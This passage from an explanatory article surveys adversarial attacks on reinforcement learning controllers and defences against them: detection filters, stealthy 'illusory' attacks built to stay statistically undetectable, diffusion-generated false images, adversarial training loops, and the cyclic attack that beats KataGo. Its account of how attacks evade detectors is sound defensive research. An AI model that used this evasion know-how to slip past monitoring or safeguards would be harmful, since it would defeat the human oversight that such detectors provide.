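The most striking result is for Ant, where a controller that seemed to keep most of its reward under SA-RL kept almost none under the newer attack. The defences still gave some protection. The first HalfCheetah controller kept more than two thirds of its reward, and an undefended Ant fell to −2,580.

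The new attack was not always the strongest. SA-RL did more damage to an undefended HalfCheetah, reducing its reward to −660, compared with −356 under the new attack. It also did more damage to a Hopper that Sun and colleagues had trained against their own attacker, reducing its reward to 1,529 rather than 2,521. The proof of optimality applies to the problem the attacker tries to solve, but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, training a neural network doesn't guarantee that it finds the best solution. The victim's score under a learned attack is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case value.

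These results are from 2021. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a far larger pool of attackers, so one unlucky training run is less likely to make an attack look weak.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker can calculate an optimal attack by planning if it has a full description of the environment and the victim's policy. Without these, it can learn one by trial and error, but it must be able to interact repeatedly with the victim and its environment. McMahan and colleagues assume that the victim's policy is the same in every episode, as it is in a frozen system, and that the attacker sees the true state as well as the victim's observations and actions. An attacker that couldn't see all of these would face a partially observable problem, and their polynomial-time result wouldn't apply directly.

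Published attacks differ in what they require. The director-and-actor attack of Sun and colleagues uses the inside of the victim's network but doesn't require the environment's rules in advance. SA-RL treats the victim as a black box, so it doesn't need access to the network, but it needs a lot of training against the victim.

A recent attack needs much less access. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, gave the attacker 20 recorded episodes of a controller behaving safely. The attacker could also practise in a matching environment, but it never inspected or tested the victim before the attack. It used the recordings and practice to build a model that predicts the next observation, a stand-in for the victim, and a score for how far a situation departs from the safe recordings.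 It then fed the real controller the false observations that looked most damaging in these models.

The attacker aimed to make the victim break safety limits, for example by speeding, whether or not it also lost reward. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average safety cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93. An operator watching the reward would have seen it fall only about 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7. Across 15 combinations of task and attack size, the attack did more harm than random noise in 12 and no more in the other 3. In 7 of those 12, it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own estimates of future reward and cost.

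Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The attack drove it off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while the robot never left the track in 20 runs with no attack or 5 with random noise. They assumed that the attacker had broken into the robot's vision software and could alter the processed camera data. They didn't show that someone could do the same by placing objects in front of the camera.

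Even this attack isn't a best response in the meta-MDP, because it looks only one step ahead. An attacker who had equally good models but planned further ahead might do more damage.

### How much secrecy helps

Keeping the policy secret can make the best attack harder to find, but it doesn't change how much harm that attack could do. In the robot experiment, Fan and colleagues measured harm as the percentage of each run that the robot spent breaking a limit or lost after leaving the track. Secrecy clearly hindered one older attack, which caused 34.7% harm when it worked through a stand-in for the victim's network and 83.9% when it could use the network itself. There is much less evidence that secrecy hindered the new attack, for which the figures were 65.2% and 81.9%. Only five runs used the victim's network, so that difference could be due to chance.

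Keeping the victim's recordings secret is also unlikely to stop the attack, because the attacker can use recordings of other controllers trained for the same task. When the researchers tried this, the median safety cost was 1.03 times what it had been with the victim's own recordings. They also tried spoiling the recordings with noise or random behaviour before the attacker learned from them. This usually weakened the attack on one drone task but strengthened it on another, by up to 25 times.

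Hiding the victim's network from the attacker can also make a defence look better than it is. Fan and colleagues tested a controller trained to act similarly on similar observations. Under their black-box attack, its safety cost on a circular driving task was 0.8, compared with 96.8 for an undefended controller. When the attacker could use the victim's network, the safety cost rose to 7.5. The defence still helped a great deal, but the black-box test had understated the remaining harm by a factor of about nine. Controllers hardened by adversarial training did much worse, with safety costs of about 65 to 72 on the same task even under the black-box attack.

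In one test, driving more cautiously protected more dependably. Controllers that normally drove more slowly on a straight course had no safety cost under the two smaller attack sizes, even when the attacker could use their networks. At the largest size, their safety cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard controller. But they earned less normal reward, between 721 and 794 instead of 853.

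### Memory and randomness in the defence

When a fixed defence has a memory, McMahan and colleagues add the contents of that memory to each meta-state. The attacker's problem then remains polynomial in the size of the environment and of the victim's policy, where the policy is written as a table with an entry for every possible history. If the victim remembers its last five observations and each has ten possible values, the table needs 100,000 entries. A long memory can therefore make an exact attack impractical to compute, though it also makes an exact defence harder to write down.

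A victim with memory stores the false observations and rewards it receives, so a single false input can influence many later decisions. If a trained victim remembers its rewards, even a reward attack can change what it does. Experiments also give little reason to rely on memory alone. The controllers with alternating training in the table above used a network with memory, and the Ant controller's score still fell from 5,359 to 220.

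Whether randomness helps the victim depends on when the attacker has to choose its attack. In an action attack, the attacker sees the victim's chosen action before deciding what to replace it with, so it already knows the result of any random choice the victim made. McMahan and colleagues conclude that randomising gives the victim no benefit when the victim can see the true state, the task has a fixed length and the attacker can't falsify observations.

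An attacker who falsifies an observation must do so before the victim draws its action, so randomness can help the victim. In the three-state example, a victim that chooses either action with equal probability has a value of 50 from every state, with or without the attack. Always choosing the first action gives 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, and always choosing the second gives about 33 from each state. The attack reduces the value of every other deterministic policy to 0. So no deterministic policy matches or beats the random one from every starting state. But the random policy is safe only because it ignores its observations, and its value is only half of the 100 that the victim could get without an attacker.

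Ordinary trained policies that randomise their actions are much less safe. Sun and colleagues attacked several Atari agents, some of which drew each move from a probability distribution. The attack still reduced one such agent's score in Seaquest from 1,752 to 4, and another's in Pong from 20 to −13. The probability of each move still depended on the image, which the attacker could change.

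## Can the agent detect the attack instead of resisting it?

Retraining an agent to resist attacks often makes it worse at its normal task. Another approach leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a filter that checks for falsified observations and repairs them before they reach the policy. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues built such a filter for simulated robots in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022).

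The filter consists of two neural networks, a detector and a denoiser. Both are autoencoders, which compress their input into a short code and then rebuild the input from that code. Their input is the sequence of observations so far. The code is partly random, so the same sequence can give slightly different outputs.

Xiong and colleagues trained the detector only on normal runs. It learned to rebuild normal observations accurately, and it rebuilds unfamiliar ones less well. If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $o'_t$ is the rebuilt version, the detector raises an alarm when

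$$\max_i \left|o_{t,i}-o'_{t,i}\right| > C,$$

where $i$ runs over the sensor readings and $C$ is a threshold. One badly rebuilt reading is enough. After an alarm, the policy receives the denoiser's output in place of the observation.

The researchers trained the denoiser on pairs of false and true observations. They took recordings of normal runs, computed the false observation an attacker would have shown at each step, and taught the denoiser to recover the true one. This meant they never had to run the robot under attack, which could have made it fall and break.

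They used two greedy attacks to make this training data. One pushes the victim's action as far as possible from its normal choice, and the other pushes it towards the action with the lowest estimated future reward. They then tested the filter against both of these, a learned attacker like SA-RL, and an attacker that plans a harmful series of actions and falsifies observations to make the victim take them.

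The tests covered five robots, each with one policy trained by TD3 and one by PPO. The filter raised the reward in all 40 combinations of victim and attack, but by different amounts. Under the first greedy attack, it raised the reward of the PPO policy for Ant from −351 to 5,404, close to the 5,538 that policy earned with the filter and no attack. Under the planning attack, it raised the reward of the PPO policy for Walker only from 1,582 to 1,741. With the filter on and no attack, the victims kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward. Compared with alternating training, the filter gave a higher average reward under attack for six of the ten victims and a higher worst reward for five.

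### An adaptive attack that helped the victim

The attackers in those tests didn't know about the filter. Xiong and colleagues then gave them access to both networks. An attacker who knows the filter has to find a false observation that still misleads the policy after denoising, or one that the detector doesn't flag. For three of the attacks, the researchers added a term for the detector to the attacker's objective, and they retrained the learned attacker against the defended victim.

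The largest additional loss was 28%, for the TD3 policy on Ant, and Xiong and colleagues describe the filter's performance under adaptive attack as reasonable. But the victim's reward fell in only 16 of the 40 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in 23.

An attacker that searches well shouldn't produce such increases, because it can go back to the old attack if the new one does less harm. Chance might explain the small increases, but not all of them. The TD3 policy on Hopper earned 2,219 under the original greedy attack and 63% more, or about 3,600, under the adaptive version. It earned 3,506 with the filter and no attack, so the adaptive attack seems to have done no harm.

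Xiong and colleagues suggest that the attack is hard because the filter is partly random and the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Both would make the search harder, but an attacker could average over many random draws and start from the old attack. It is also unclear what the attacker was trying to do. In the main text, it reduces the detector's error, as one would expect, but in the appendix's formulas it increases a similar error. If the experiments followed the appendix, the attacker may have been setting off the alarm instead of avoiding it.

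It is fairer to judge the filter by the more damaging version of each attack. For the PPO policy on Ant, that is still the old attack on estimated future reward, which left the victim with a score of 1,042. For the TD3 policy, it is the adaptive version of the same attack, which cut the score from a normal 5,804 to about 1,770. The filter helped in both cases, but a better search might have found a more damaging attack.

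### When no test can work

A stronger detector would be harder to evade, but some attacks are beyond the reach of any detector. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, proposed attacks that keep the victim's experience close to what it would normally be. Let $\tau$ be the record of everything the victim observes and does in an episode. Write $P_0(\tau)$ for the probability of that record without an attack and $P_\nu(\tau)$ for its probability under attack $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack reduces the victim's reward as far as possible while satisfying

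$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_0}\left[\log\frac{P_0(\tau)}{P_\nu(\tau)}\right]\le\epsilon.$$

The quantity on the left is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single record, the logarithm measures how strongly the record favours "no attack" over "attack". The divergence averages this evidence over normal episodes.

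When the divergence is zero, every record is exactly as likely with an attacker as without one. Any test that sorts records into "alarm" and "no alarm" must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. If it gives false alarms in 3% of normal episodes, it also catches 3% of attacked ones, which is no better than sounding the alarm at random. More data or a larger network can't change this. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a perfect illusory attack.

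A small but nonzero divergence limits how well any test can detect the attack. With a false-alarm rate of 3% and a divergence of 0.01, for example, no test can catch more than about 6% of attacked episodes. But evidence accumulates, so over 100 independent episodes the total divergence is 1 and the limit rises to about 69%. An attacker who plans to stay for months therefore needs a much smaller $\epsilon$ than one who needs only a single episode.

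Engineers who study attacks on physical control systems use the same measure. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) cites a result that minimising the divergence is equivalent to minimising the probability of detection in the long run. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over a limited time.

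### A worked example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the price of staying undetected with a task that lasts one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses between two actions. The correct action earns 2 in A and 1/2 in B, and the wrong one earns nothing; these rewards reproduce the returns that the researchers report. Without an attack, the victim expects

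$$\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=1.$$

An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, so the victim always chooses the wrong action and earns 0. But the victim now observes A two thirds of the time instead of one third. The divergence is $\tfrac13\ln 2$, or about 0.23, so after 20 episodes the evidence would typically favour an attack by about 100 to 1.

To remain undetectable, the attacker has to keep the victim's observations in their normal proportions. It always shows B when the state is A, and it shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim then observes A with probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$, exactly as before. It earns nothing in A and acts correctly half the time in B, so its expected reward is

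$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16.$$

The threat of detection saves the victim only 1/6, and it still loses five sixths of its reward.

The calculation assumes that the victim can't check its reward separately. If it could, a victim that normally averages 1 per episode would soon notice a drop to 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can't make this check after deployment, and their detector uses only observations and actions. The assumption is realistic for many robots, which don't receive a score once deployed, but less so for a trading program that can check its bank balance.

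### Tests against a detector and human viewers

Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusory attacks for simulated control tasks. The attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image, which is just as likely as the true one. It then simulates how the mirrored system would respond to the victim's actions and shows the victim the result. The victim sees a system that behaves normally, but it chooses its actions for the simulated state rather than the real one. The attacker needs an accurate model of the environment and full control of the victim's observations.

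The researchers also trained $\epsilon$-illusory attacks, which could change each observation by only a limited amount, and compared them with a conventional learned attack under the same limit. The victim's detector had learned from normal runs, and they set it to flag about 3% of normal episodes. Each table cell gives the victim's reward, then the share of episodes the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | Learned attack | $\epsilon$-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
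|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189; 3.2% | −1,387; 100% | −980; 3.6% | −1,205; 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500; 3.2% | 9; 100% | 11; 3.7% | 30; 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595; 3.1% | −1,644; 100% | −241; 0% | 6; 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958; 2.8% | −762; 95.6% | −261; 1.6% | 679; 3.1% |

In CartPole, where the victim balances a pole on a cart, avoiding detection barely weakened the attack. On Hopper, the perfect attack left the victim with 71% of its normal reward, so this kind of attack isn't always very damaging.

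The results show only that $\epsilon$-illusory attacks can evade this detector. During training, the researchers replaced the divergence with a simpler penalty, the squared distance between each false observation and the one that would normally have followed the previous observation. They also adjusted the permitted size of the penalty to the detector's sensitivity in each task. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes but none of the attacked ones. At zero divergence those rates should match, so the attacked episodes must have differed from normal ones, perhaps by being too regular. Another test might detect that difference.

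Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students an introductory video of Pendulum and CartPole, then asked them whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system as the introduction. The students marked 34% of the normal clips as different, 32% of those with an $\epsilon$-illusory attack and 81% of those with the conventional learned attack. The difference between 34% and 32% was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and none of the students knew what the study was about. An engineer who works with the machine every day might do better.

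### Limits on one step and limits on a whole run

"Stealthy" has a different meaning here from the one McMahan and colleagues give it. Their allowed set limits each replaced observation separately, while the KL bound limits how much the attack can change the probabilities of whole runs. An attack can satisfy either limit without satisfying the other. In CartPole, the detector still flagged 80.5% of the conventional learned attack's episodes when the attack could change each observation by only a quarter as much. Each false observation was close to the true one, but together they didn't follow the pole's normal motion. The perfect illusory attack can show the agent observations far from the true ones at every step, as long as the sequence follows the environment's normal behaviour.

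This also makes the attacker's best response harder to compute. An attacker in the meta-MDP doesn't need to remember earlier time steps, but an illusory attacker has to remember what it has already shown the agent, because each new observation must be consistent with the previous ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that their constraint can't be written as a sum of terms for individual steps, so the polynomial-time method of McMahan and colleagues doesn't directly apply.

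An attacker who changes actions instead of observations can hide in some cases but not in others. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025) gives small examples of both. In one, the victim chooses evenly between two actions, one of which leads to a certain next state 80% of the time and the other 20%. If the attacker changes that even split, the state occurs more or less often, which would eventually expose the attacker. In another, the attacker can use an action that earns less without changing the pattern of states.

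Other researchers define stealth by what an operator is likely to monitor. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an attack as stealthy if the victims' reward stays high while their safety cost rises, as happened in Fan and colleagues' driving attack.

### False images with different content

The original illusory attacks are hard to apply to camera images. *CIVA* (2026) adapts them to images by penalising the distance between each false frame and a prediction of the clean one. The penalty applies to each frame separately, so it doesn't give the guarantee that comes with zero divergence.

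*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* presents a different attack, called SHIFT. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in stages. The model learns from normal play to produce a plausible next frame from recent frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT steers each stage towards images that make the victim choose a worse action, and uses an autoencoder to keep the result realistic.

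One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history. If a car is approaching a crosswalk, SHIFT-O might erase the pedestrian and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The other version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false history it has already shown. SHIFT-I might make the car appear to have passed the crosswalk when the car hasn't reached that point.

The researchers argue that existing image defences look strong largely because the usual attacks only add noise, which rarely changes what an image shows. Their tests in Pong support this. A defence called DMBP uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true image. With one type of agent, it kept the score at 20.8 out of 21 under a conventional attack that reduced the undefended agent to −21. The defended score fell to −12.3 under SHIFT-O and to −20.0 under SHIFT-I. A denoiser has no noise to remove if the false image shows the ball in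 another believable position.

SHIFT-O was much weaker when it could alter only a quarter of the frames. In the game Freeway, an agent with DMBP then scored 31.0, compared with 34.1 without an attack. SHIFT-I still cut the score to 14.6, but the one-quarter limit applies only to how often it steers the victim towards a mistake. It also has to supply false frames in between to keep the sequence consistent.

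The evidence that SHIFT escapes detection is less convincing. Two alarms based on changes between consecutive frames missed both versions of SHIFT in Freeway, but they also missed a one-degree rotation of the image. SHIFT scored very well on a measure of realism, but that measure came from the autoencoder that guided the attack. A detector trained only on clean images and ordinary diffusion-generated images caught over 95% of the ordinary diffusion images but less than 5% of SHIFT's. The researchers describe this test as an initial investigation. A detector trained on SHIFT's images might do better, at least until the attacker adapted to it.

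### What detection can still do

SHIFT has weaknesses that a defender can exploit. According to its developers, existing image attacks do at most two of three things: change what the image means, stay consistent with what the victim has already seen, and stay close to the truth. SHIFT-O makes a pedestrian vanish between frames, which a sufficiently good detector could notice. SHIFT-I keeps its false images consistent with earlier ones, but a single true observation can expose the attack if the victim receives it before the harm is done. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control may therefore help more than a better test on the first one.

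An alarm also has to lead to a useful response. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar conditions, lists three: the agent can hand over the decision, intervene or switch to a safe controller. When Franzmeyer and colleagues compared attacks, they gave the attacker no credit for any episode that the detector flagged, in effect assuming that an alarm always prevents the harm. But an alarm half a second before a collision would do little to help a car. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the detector. An attacker might trigger false alarms on purpose to get either result.

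Newer detectors need less computation. *DEEDEE* (2025) presents one that uses two features, while an earlier detector, DEXTER, used hundreds. But much of this work is about broken sensors and gradual changes in the environment, which nobody designs to get past a detector. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* recommends testing on kinds of anomaly that developers haven't seen, even when there is no attacker, because developers can tune a detector to a public set of examples.

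Detection can still force an attacker to use a less damaging attack. In HalfCheetah, the conventional attack reduced the reward to −1,644 but was detectable, while the quieter attack, with the same limit on each observation, reduced it to −241. In McMahan and colleagues' terms, a good detector removes options from the allowed set. The policy has to withstand the remaining options, and sometimes it can do so without detecting anything. In the one-step example, a victim that ignores its observation and always takes the correct action for state A earns 2/3 whatever the attacker shows it.

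## Does training against an attacker that keeps learning produce a robust agent?

Gleave and colleagues retrained the humanoid runner for only one round. It beat the blocker it had practised against, then lost to a new one. A designer could keep training new attackers and retraining the victim against each one until no attacker does much damage. The victim's robustness would then no longer depend on guessing the attack in advance. Researchers have proved that a careful version of this process works in small games, but nine rounds were not enough in a large experiment on the game of Go.

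### Taking turns

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes the training loop for attacks on observations, a method called ATLA ("alternating training with learned adversaries").

1. The researchers freeze the victim, let the attacker practise on it and use the recorded steps to improve the attacker's network.
2. They freeze the attacker and let the victim act on the false observations. The victim earns the true reward, and they use these steps to improve its network.
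3. They return to step 1.

Each side updated its network on only one batch of experience before the other side's turn, so neither ever trained against a fully trained opponent.

The victim has the harder task, because it can't see the true state and may need memory to do well. The researchers showed this on a small grid with a target and several traps, where the attacker could make the victim believe it was in a neighbouring cell. Under this attack, the policy that was best without an attacker kept walking into a trap. A planning program found a policy that earned almost the full reward against the same attacker, using only eight internal memory states. Such programs can't handle large tasks, so for simulated robots the researchers tried a neural network with a memory.

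The table gives each victim's lowest average reward under six kinds of attack, which together included hundreds of attackers. The second column of results is for victims trained against an older attack, which follows the gradient of the victim's estimated future reward and doesn't learn from experience.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Trained against the older attack | Alternating training | Alternating training with memory |
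|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 291 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 733 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Training against the older attack left two of the four robots worse off than ordinary training did, while alternating training helped all four. Memory helped little without alternating training, and victims with memory but ordinary training scored between −886 and 1,259. The reduction in normal performance varied by robot. With no attack, HalfCheetah's reward fell from 7,117 to 5,766 under alternating training with memory, while Ant's hardly changed. Results also varied considerably between training runs, so the researchers trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness.

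In the 2021 experiments on Ant, the victim's lowest score after alternating training rose from 716 to 3,765 when the researchers also trained it to choose similar actions for similar observations. The stronger attack of Sun and colleagues soon cut the same kind of controller's score to 220. One likely reason is that the attacker used in training never found the most damaging attacks, so the victim never practised against them.

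### An attacker that needs no practice of its own

Alternating training also takes many steps in the environment. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, put the number at twice the usual, because the attacker and the victim need separate practice runs. It is also hard to save steps by reusing old ones. An off-policy algorithm learns partly from records made by earlier versions of an agent, but a record of how an earlier victim reacted is a poor guide for an attacker facing the current one.

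Their method, VALT, does without the attacker's practice runs. Suppose $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the victim can expect if it takes action $a$ in the true state $s$ and the attacker does its worst from then on. The attacker's value for showing the false state $\tilde s$ is then

$$Q_{\text{att}}(s,\tilde s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

This is the negative of the victim's expected reward from acting in $s$ as it would act in $\tilde s$. The victim has to learn $Q$ anyway, so the designer can work out the attacker's choice from $Q$ instead of training a second agent. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this relation holds for any fixed victim policy.

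The method also softens the attacker by penalizing it for straying from a reference distribution, such as uniform noise within the allowed limits, so it doesn't always show the worst allowed observation. With a heavy penalty, the imagined attacker may be milder than a real one. Errors in the victim's $Q$ estimates also carry over to the attacker, so it may miss a weakness that those estimates don't show.

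In their example, such training should teach an agent crossing a valley to take a short, narrow bridge in clear weather but a longer, wider one in fog. Training the agent to respond smoothly to small changes in its input won't teach it this, because the better choice depends on how well it will be able to see later.

### When the loop settles down

If the agent and the attacker take turns adapting to each other, they can cycle forever, as happened when the designer kept switching between defences 1 and 2 in the payoff table. Rock, paper, scissors has the same problem if each side always switches fully to its best response.

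Small steps don't fix this. If both sides simultaneously shift their probabilities by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that helps them, they spiral away from the equal mix. The sum of their squared distances from it grows by a factor of $1+3\eta^2$ per step until some move's probability reaches zero. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) tried both best responses and small steps, with the players updating together or in turn. The victim remained easy to exploit in all four versions.

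Their remedy is to let the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In the extreme case, the attacker finds a best response every round, and the victim then takes one small step in reply. Here is an invented run in which the victim loses 1 point for each lost game and shifts 0.05 of its probability at each step.

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Attacker's best response | Victim's average loss |
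|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | paper | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | paper | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | paper | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | rock | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | paper | 0.05 |

At step 0 the victim overuses rock, so the attacker plays paper. If the victim switched entirely to scissors in response, it could then lose every game to an attacker playing rock. Shifting only slightly towards scissors reduces its worst-case loss to 0.05 and keeps it close to an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. A smaller shift would bring it closer to the equal mix.

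Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for games with many states, in which the attacker controls another agent in the victim's environment. The attacker may have only partial control, as when someone hijacks a drone that sometimes still follows its original program. At each step the other agent follows the attacker's policy $\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat\alpha$ otherwise. The victim's exploitability is

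$$\operatorname{Expl}(\pi)=-\min_{\alpha}V\big(\pi,\,(1-\epsilon)\hat\alpha+\epsilon\alpha\big),$$

so a lower number means a better worst case. After $T$ rounds of training, the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ that the victim has passed through satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Expl}(\pi_t)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\operatorname{Expl}(\pi)+\delta.$$

The number of rounds grows only polynomially as the permitted error $\delta$ shrinks and as the number of states and actions rises. The guarantee also holds for a version that needs less computation, in which the attacker and the victim each take one step per round, provided the attacker's steps are much larger. The proof sets the attacker's step in proportion to $\delta^4$ and the victim's to $\delta^8$, so for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large.

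The theorem covers policies written as tables, with a separate probability for every action in every state, not neural networks. It also requires the starting positions to give enough weight to the states that matter later. Its guarantee applies to the average over the whole run, so the designer should pick one of the victim's past policies at random instead of keeping the last. Liu and colleagues expect that known techniques can extend the result to the last policy and to estimates from sampled games. Both agents see the true state in this model, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the ATLA loop converges. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that with false observations, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state, and so no such policy for the loop to converge to.

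The same work bounds the damage that partial control can do. With rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's value changes by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is $20{,}000\epsilon$, but no policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless the attacker has control less than 0.5% of the time.

In Kuhn poker, a game small enough for a program to find exact best responses, victims trained against those responses became hard to exploit fastest and varied least between runs. Giving the attacker a sufficiently faster learning rate than the victim worked nearly as well. The researchers also tried the faster learning rate on simulated sumo wrestlers, then froze the trained victims and trained new attackers against them. These attackers won less often against the victim whose original attacker had learned faster than against victims trained with an attacker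 that learned at the same rate, by self-play, or by fictitious play, which trains each player against its opponent's past behaviour. A stronger attacker might have won more often, because nobody can compute an exact best response in the sumo game.

### Keeping the old opponents

Training the victim only against the latest attacker can make it forget earlier opponents, as happened with one copy of the retrained runner. Population methods address this by keeping the old policies.

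The best-known of these methods is PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It keeps a pool of policies for each side, plays the two pools against each other and records the results in a table. It uses the table to work out how each side should mix its existing policies. It then trains a best response for each side against the other's mixture, adds it to that side's pool and repeats.

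In rock, paper, scissors, suppose both players' pools contain only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. Paper is now the best choice in each pool, and the best response to it is scissors, so both add that too. With all three moves available, the best strategy is to play each one third of the time. No move does better against this mixture, so the process stops. Players who forgot their earlier moves would instead cycle through the three forever.

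In any finite game with exact best responses, a population method of this kind must eventually stop, at the latest when it has added every deterministic policy. This guarantee has little practical value for neural networks, because the number of possible policies is enormous and each new one requires a full training run. Liu and colleagues note that population methods have worked well in experiments but have no proven limit on how long they take in general games. The pool also contains only the opponents that training has found, so if the attacker's training misses a weakness, the victim never practises against attacks that exploit it, however many old opponents it keeps.

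### The cyclic attack on Go programs

Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that an opponent that loses to human amateurs could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. This happened in a game that seems well suited to producing robust agents. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and because Go is a contest, learning to play well includes learning to resist clever opponents.

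In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring, which often covers a large part of the board. A human player can easily avoid this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

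KataGo chooses each move using a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search, which explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits per move. More visits give it more chances to correct a mistake, but they don't remove the cyclic weakness. Even with ten million visits per move, the original KataGo lost 72% of its games to the attack.

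*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each finished victim. The attacker could see what the victim's network would do in any position but couldn't see inside it. The attacker always searched with 600 visits per move. During training, it played a frozen victim that used little search at first and more as the attacker improved. The table gives each attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the victim's. The first three rows are from Wang and colleagues.

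| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
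| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the loop | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | fresh cyclic | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
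| Transformer | original cyclic | 512 | 393% | 2.5% |
| Transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

### Positions made by hand

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first of these defences. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and from December 2022, 0.08% of these games started from hand-made positions typical of the cyclic attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new versions of the attack.

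The original attacker's win rate against the defended program fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the attacker against that program and report that its win rate recovered to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. Their introduction doesn't include the search setting for that figure. The setting matters a lot, since a retrained cyclic attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but in only 27% at 65,536.

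They also found a different weakness by starting training from an early version of the attacker that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two of its stones. It then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input already marks forbidden moves. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more. After the researchers disclosed it, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the defence had not caused the weakness.

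In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the latest cyclic attacker's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then took a cyclic attacker that Wang and colleagues had trained in 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker built a larger, longer ring than before, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

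### Nine rounds of attack and defence

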